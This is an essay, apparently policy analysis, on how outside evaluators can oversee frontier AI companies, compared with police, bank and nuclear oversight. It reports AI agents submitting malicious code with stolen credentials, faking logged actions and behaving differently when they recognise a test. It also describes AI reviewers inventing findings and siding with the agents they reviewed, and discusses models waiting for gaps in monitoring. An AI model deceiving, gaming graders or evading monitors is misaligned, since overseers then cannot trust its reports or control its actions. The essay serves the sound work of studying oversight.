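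The two methods can be combined. If 3,000 clean runs show that agents attempt something serious less than once in 1,000 runs, and the monitoring misses fewer than 1 attempt in 100, then undetected attempts should occur less than once in 100,000 runs. This takes 3,300 checks instead of 300,000, although confidence in the combined figure falls to about 90% because either estimate could be wrong. Multiplying the two rates is the weak point, because it assumes that agents are equally likely to misbehave whether or not anyone would notice. A model trying to escape detection would wait for a gap in the monitoring. The staged violations therefore have to include those that a capable and deceptive model would choose, and evaluators can only guess what those are.

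Minor violations, such as an agent working around a restriction to finish a task, are common enough for monitors to sample, as they do in policing. They are worth tracking, but nobody yet knows how well they predict a catastrophe.

### Models that recognise a test

A police monitor samples records of conduct that has already taken place. An officer may behave better on camera, but cannot know which of last year's files the monitor will draw. An AI evaluator more often sets up a situation and watches what the model does, so the model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

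Apollo Research counts this as one of three main reasons why testing a finished model falls short. When it announced the pilot at OpenAI, it summarised their earlier work together, which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. The work also found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour their graders' preferences over the user's instructions. A good score may therefore mean that a model behaves well, or that it has learned what graders like. More tests of the same kind don't help to distinguish the two, because even three hundred thousand clean runs in situations that the model recognises as tests set no upper limit on its misbehaviour elsewhere.

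Police monitors would suggest looking at records of real work. Embedded evaluators can do this, which is a large part of the case for embedding them, but the quantity of records makes it difficult.

### More logs than people can read

METR and Redwood Research had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI, many of them several million tokens long, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a transcript of just one million tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

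The evaluators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and the evaluators did not notice the gap for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the evaluators asked a second AI reviewer to re-examine the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission.

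GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents involved. METR noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out. A police monitor in this position would be asking officers from the unit under investigation to choose which footage to watch. The records were not entirely reliable either, because agents had faked some of their logged actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The fakes that the evaluators found were small and obvious, and they might have missed more skilful ones.

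People alone could not have done an investigation of this size in six days, so the evaluators had to choose between flawed AI reading and almost no reading. To find out how complete their data were, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Future evaluators could also use sampling to measure the AI reviewers' errors, by having people recheck a random selection of verdicts. They could also hide known violations among the transcripts to see how many the AI reviewers miss, and use a model from a different developer.

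These checks do not cover records that never reach the evaluators. OpenAI selected the transcripts by computer search and attested that it had not redacted them. The evaluators saw no sign of redaction, but they could not inspect the underlying systems themselves. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide, and think the top two are not yet technically or organisationally possible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

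### Evidence that helps rivals or attackers

Most police evidence can be public once the monitor has removed names and private details. Cleveland's monitor, for instance, can publish examples of badly justified stops without teaching anyone to make more of them. But evidence about AI can be harmful or valuable in itself. An attacker can learn where to look from a precise account of a gap in a company's monitoring, and details of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help a competitor do the same.

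Anthropic gave the second reason for its redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. Second opinions are most useful when evidence is this ambiguous, but the redactions prevented outside experts from offering them. Anthropic's concern may be sincere, since faster competitors could make the whole field more dangerous. But the company also has an obvious commercial interest in secrecy, and readers cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction.

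Some evidence becomes safer to publish with time. An evaluator can describe a security hole after the company has closed it. For the rest, the sensible compromise is to share it with more people without making it public. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to company boards and sometimes to regulators. Another evaluation group could also read the same evidence on the company's premises and publish only whether it agreed with the first. Patent lawsuits already work somewhat like this. As Charnock and colleagues explain, the other side's reviewers read source code on secured computers and cannot take copies away.

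Each additional reader of confidential material is another possible source of leaks. METR's policy sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, the most restricted of which is siloed internally (METR, 2026). Even so, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Embedded evaluators reduce this risk if they leave the evidence on the developer's machines, but the developer then controls that evidence.

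### A company can walk away

A city cannot leave court-ordered police oversight at will. Oakland could not end its oversight after paying for it for 20 years, and Cleveland cannot move to another country to escape its judge, as an AI developer might. A developer with a voluntary contract can also decline to renew it, and the companies in METR's spring study could have left partway through without public notice.

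Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses as one way to reassure nervous developers, who could withdraw even before an evaluator published its findings. These clauses would probably attract more participants. But the companies with the worst findings would have the most reason to withdraw, so the published reports would make the industry look safer than it was.

Voluntary evaluation also puts willing companies at a disadvantage. An evaluator's files can end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, for example, a federal judge ordered the company to hand over a consultant's report on it. A developer that refuses outside evaluation avoids both that risk and any embarrassing findings.

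The companies' freedom to leave affects the evaluators too, and METR has been unusually frank about this. Its dependence on good relations with the companies influenced which redactions it contested and led it to offer the silent exit in its spring study. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though a legislator or customer might want those more than anything else in the study. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, METR wrote that it was "consciously aware" that it might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents. This influenced its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions.

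METR stands by its conclusions in both cases, and nothing suggests that they were wrong. But readers cannot judge the importance of what METR chose to leave out. A police monitor also has reasons to stay on good terms with a chief, but the chief, unlike an AI developer, cannot cancel the monitor's next visit.

It is somewhat reassuring that METR has not yet lost access for criticizing a company. In May it publicly rejected the reasoning in part of an Anthropic risk report, and five months later Anthropic gave it much wider access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the Hugging Face investigation. After the evaluators pointed out gaps in the data in their early drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data. But both companies were under intense public scrutiny at the time and had much to lose by shutting out a critic. The arrangement has not been tested by a damaging finding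 when few people are paying attention. Evaluators will depend on a company's goodwill unless the law requires it to admit them.

### Plenty of money, few evaluators

Cities complain about the cost of monitors, and wanting to stop paying gives them at least some reason to finish their reforms. A frontier developer would hardly notice such a bill, so the cost would give it little reason to do the same. Evaluators are not short of money either. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, roughly two and a half times what Chicago paid its monitoring team in seven years.

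Qualified people are much harder to find. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview, quotes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as saying that METR can raise the funds it needs but that a lack of talent limits its growth. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000. If it sent a team the size of Apollo's at OpenAI (six people) to each of five developers, it would have five of its 35 staff left for other work.

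Lawmakers will run into the same shortage. A proposal in Massachusetts would give private verification bodies early access to models and the power to question developers. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system and that training more may take longer than many expect. Politics may reduce the supply further. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism.

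Police monitorships could draw on a ready supply of retired chiefs. Frontier AI is too young to have many retired experts, and a large share of the people who understand its systems work for the companies under review. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialities, and would let organisations form consortia so that no single one has to know everything. Dividing up the work should help, because security firms already do some of it, such as testing who can open which systems and whether staff respond to alerts. Specialists such as METR and Apollo could then concentrate on how the models behave. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to produce more evaluators over time. It probably will, but the models are improving faster than anyone can train an experienced investigator.

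### Other kinds of inspector

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors fit AI companies better than police monitors do on several of these points. Bank examiners can begin without an alleged violation, return for as long as the bank operates, and keep most of what they learn confidential. Charnock and colleagues add that some senior American examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. The inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants have a legal right to the same access as regular employees, which is close to what Altman promised voluntarily. Because meltdowns are rare and inspectors can't wait for them to happen, they check the safeguards. Corporate monitors, whom companies usually accept as part of settling a case of alleged wrongdoing, are a worse fit. Like police monitors, they arrive after an accusation and typically leave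 within a few years. The best oversight for AI would therefore combine the permanence and confidentiality of bank examination with a nuclear inspector's access. It would still need technical standards and trained staff, which banking and nuclear regulators have had decades to develop. It would also need a way to inspect a system that, unlike a reactor, may behave more safely when it detects an inspection.
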